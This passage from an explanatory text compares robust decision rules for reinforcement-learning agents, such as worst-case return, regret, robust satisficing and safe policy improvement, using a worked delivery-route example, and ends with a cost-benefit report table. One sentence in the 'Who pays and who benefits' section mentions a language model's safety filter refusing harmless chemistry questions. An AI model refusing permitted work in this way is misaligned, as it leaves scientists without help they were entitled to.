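| Maximize nominal return with a capped gap | Cap of 50% | Main road |
| Maximize nominal return with a capped gap | Cap of 30% | Ring road |
| Maximize nominal return with a capped gap | Cap of 20% | Staying put |
| Maximize the guaranteed improvement | Vans now use the bridge | Bridge |
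| Maximize the guaranteed improvement | Vans now use the ring road | Main road or ring road |

Every rule can select the main road, but most can also select another route. The rules disagree because they compare a low return with different baselines: the best route in the same conditions, a target, the same route on a good day, or the route already in use.

The main road and the ring road both have a worst-case return of 60, so maximizing worst-case return doesn't decide between them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) breaks such ties by also requiring the highest possible return when conditions are not fully adversarial. It proves that such a policy always exists and shows how to compute it with little extra computation. For the delivery agent, that policy is to take the main road.

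The **regret** of a route is the best return available in the actual conditions minus the route's own return. The largest regret is 260 for the bridge, 6 for the main road, 20 for the ring road and 100 for staying put, so the main road is the best choice by this measure, without a tie-break. An agent that may randomize can do slightly better by taking the bridge on 2.3% of trips, which is the break-even probability. Its average regret is then 5.9 whether the bridge is open or closed. But its worst-case return falls from 60 to 54, so an agent that maximizes worst-case return would not randomize this way.

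Regret can also make a choice depend on an option that the agent rejects. Suppose a customer offers an express contract that returns 400 if the bridge is open and −1,000 if it is closed. The contract's largest regret is 1,060, so the agent turns it down. But the offer raises the main road's largest regret to 306 and the bridge's to 300, so the agent now takes the bridge.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, let the planner name an acceptable target instead of choosing the size of an uncertainty set. The planner then looks for the solution that holds to the target best as conditions move away from the nominal model. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) gives a version for returns, in which the **fragility** of a policy is the largest value, over all other models P, of

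(target − return under P) / (distance of P from the nominal model)

The fragility is infinite if the nominal return misses the target. For the four routes, the distance can be the probability of a closure. With a target of 90, the main road has a fragility of 30, the bridge has a fragility of 290, and the other two routes miss the target. With a target of 95, only the bridge meets the target, however low its return is in a closure.

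The target is often a percentage. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, follow Long and colleagues in allowing costs to exceed the lowest nominal cost by a set percentage. Similarly, if the delivery agent accepts 5% less than the best return, its target is 95 and it selects the bridge. But such a target depends on where the zero of the return is set, as a percentage price does. If every return were 1,000 points higher, the main road and the ring road would meet the target even in a closure. A target in dollars or minutes avoids this problem. A target is also easier to interpret than the size of an uncertainty set, and Li, Xu and Zhan found that results depended less on the exact target than on the exact size of the set.

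Andam and colleagues cap the gap between nominal and worst-case return at a fraction of the agent's nominal return. The gap is 34 points on the main road, or 36% of its nominal return, and 20 points on the ring road, or 25%. A cap of 30% therefore rules out the main road and permits the ring road, although the ring road is worse when the bridge is open and no better when it is closed. A cap of 20% permits only staying put. An agent can meet the cap by lowering its nominal return without raising its worst-case return. A floor under the worst-case return avoids this problem. Training also enforces the cap only approximately. One of their hopping robots, trained with a cap of 20%, lost 43% of its nominal return under attack.

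In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) compare each new policy with the one already in use, under every set of conditions, and choose the policy whose smallest improvement is largest. If the vans already use the bridge, every other route does worse on open days, so the agent keeps using the bridge. If the vans use the ring road, switching to the main road gains 14 points on open days and loses nothing in a closure. Because the rule only protects against changes for the worse, it suits a hospital whose treatment policy has worked well, but not a company that already takes too much risk.

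Comparing policies under the same conditions avoids a flaw in the common test that the new policy's lowest return must be at least the old policy's highest. The ring road would fail this test against itself, because its lowest return is 60 and its highest is 80. If the current policy's return is certain, as with staying put, the rule by Petrik and colleagues is the same as maximizing worst-case return.

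Ou and Bi group this rule with robust satisficing as responses to the excessive pessimism of worst-case optimization. These two are also the only rules in the table that can result in the van taking the bridge among the four routes.

### The dispute over worst-case rules

Suppose the bridge closes once in a million trips. An agent that maximizes worst-case return still avoids it, and gives up about 6 million points for every 260 it saves. People who judge decisions by expected value object that no sensible rule can ignore probability to this extent. They add that designers already use probabilities to choose the uncertainty set, leaving out meteor strikes only because they are so unlikely.

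In *Tough enough*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a related concern about planning under deep uncertainty, where people can list what might happen but can't rank the possibilities by likelihood. Planners in this field often favour policies that do well across a wide range of scenarios. But a measure of that range's width seems to act as a probability. If the planner lists two scenarios, open and closed, the bridge does well in half of them. If the planner splits closure into floods, accidents, strikes and repairs, the bridge does well in only a fifth. Mogensen and Thorstad think defenders of this approach may be able to answer the concern.

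Defenders reply that the probabilities are often guesses. For example, a 1% chance of closure for a bridge that has never closed may be little more than a guess. Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015), in *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math*, argue that many real problems are too uncertain and complicated for realistic mathematical models, and recommend strategies that people can adapt after a surprise.

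Their other argument is that some losses are permanent. If the bridge has a 1% chance of closing on each trip, it has the higher average return. But over 100 independent trips, the chance of at least one closure is 63%. If a single stranded load would bankrupt the company, a closure would prevent it from collecting the later returns that give the bridge its higher average.

An expected-value calculation can include the bankruptcy in the loss. If bankruptcy would also destroy 10,000 points of future profit, the break-even probability falls to 0.06%, so the ban is easily worthwhile at a probability of 1%. Defenders can answer that the 10,000 is another guess, and that people don't agree on how to value some losses, such as a death.

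The break-even probability narrows this dispute, because the company only has to decide whether *p* is above or below it. If all credible estimates lie between 5% and 30%, both sides should accept the ban. If they all lie below 1% and the company can easily absorb the loss, the worst-case rule is hard to defend. A climate policy study by Robalino and Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, similarly mapped which policy did better under different probabilities instead of using a single set. Carbon taxes combined with technology subsidies did better than taxes alone if both severe climate damage and certain economic conditions were at least moderately likely.

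When the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, more data can help. By the same calculation as for rare accidents, 132 independent trips without a closure would put the 95% upper bound on *p* below 2.3%. If the bankruptcy is included, the company would need about 5,100 such trips. The case for worst-case rules is therefore strongest for rare, permanent losses, where the break-even probability is too low to test, and weaker for frequent, recoverable ones. In *Robust Conic Satisficing*, Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021) consider classical worst-case models well justified in engineering but not necessarily the best way to manage business risks.

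### Who pays and who benefits

A break-even calculation counts a point equally whoever gains or loses it. Suppose again that each crossing does 50 points of damage to the old bridge, which the city owns. On an open day, the ban loses the company 6 points and saves the city 50, so it is worthwhile overall even if the bridge never closes. But a company that considers only its own returns will reject the ban if the closure rate is below 2.3%. The city could solve this by giving the company 10 points per trip to stay off the bridge.

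Insurance can create a similar conflict. If an insurer covers 200 of the 260 points that the ban would save in a closure, the closure probability at which the ban breaks even for the company rises from 2.3% to 9.1%. Between those two probabilities, the ban is worth having overall, but the company has no financial reason to adopt it.

A constraint can also move harm to people who had no part in the decision, such as children at a school on the main road. A single total can hide this, because the company's savings may outweigh a small risk to the children. Maximizing worst-case return does not help if the return includes only the company's money. Similarly, when a language model's safety filter refuses harmless questions about chemistry, much of the burden falls on scientists, while the people it protects may never use the model. Evaluators should therefore list each group's losses and benefits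 separately.

### A one-page report on the ban

The example below assumes that the evaluators know the return of each route and have also trained five pairs of agents.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Never take the bridge |
| Baseline class | Bridge, main road, ring road, staying put; the agent commits at the depot |
| Restricted class | Main road, ring road, staying put |
| Baseline agent | Highest nominal return: bridge (100 open, −200 closed) |
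| Restricted agent | Highest nominal return: main road (94 open, 60 closed) |
| Second comparator | Best robust agent: main road |
| Nominal price | 6 points, exact; 6% of the difference between the bridge and staying put |
| Measured gap | 6 points; 95% interval 2.4 to 9.6, from five pairs of training runs |
| Conditions tested | Bridge open and bridge closed, for all four routes |
| Benefit in worst-case return | 260 points over the baseline agent; 0 over the best robust agent |
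| Benefit outside the return | 50 points less damage to the bridge per avoided crossing, if the city's estimate is right |
| Break-even probability | 2.3% of trips; 0.9% to 3.6% over the interval for the gap; 0.2% to 19% if the benefit is wrong by a factor of ten |
| Closure rate | Unknown; 132 independent trips without a closure would put it below 2.3% with 95% confidence |
| Who pays | The company, on days when the bridge is open |
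| Who benefits | The company and its insurer during closures; the city on every avoided crossing |
| Not tested | Landslides, fog, closures that begin after the van has left, closure warnings, extra traffic past the school |
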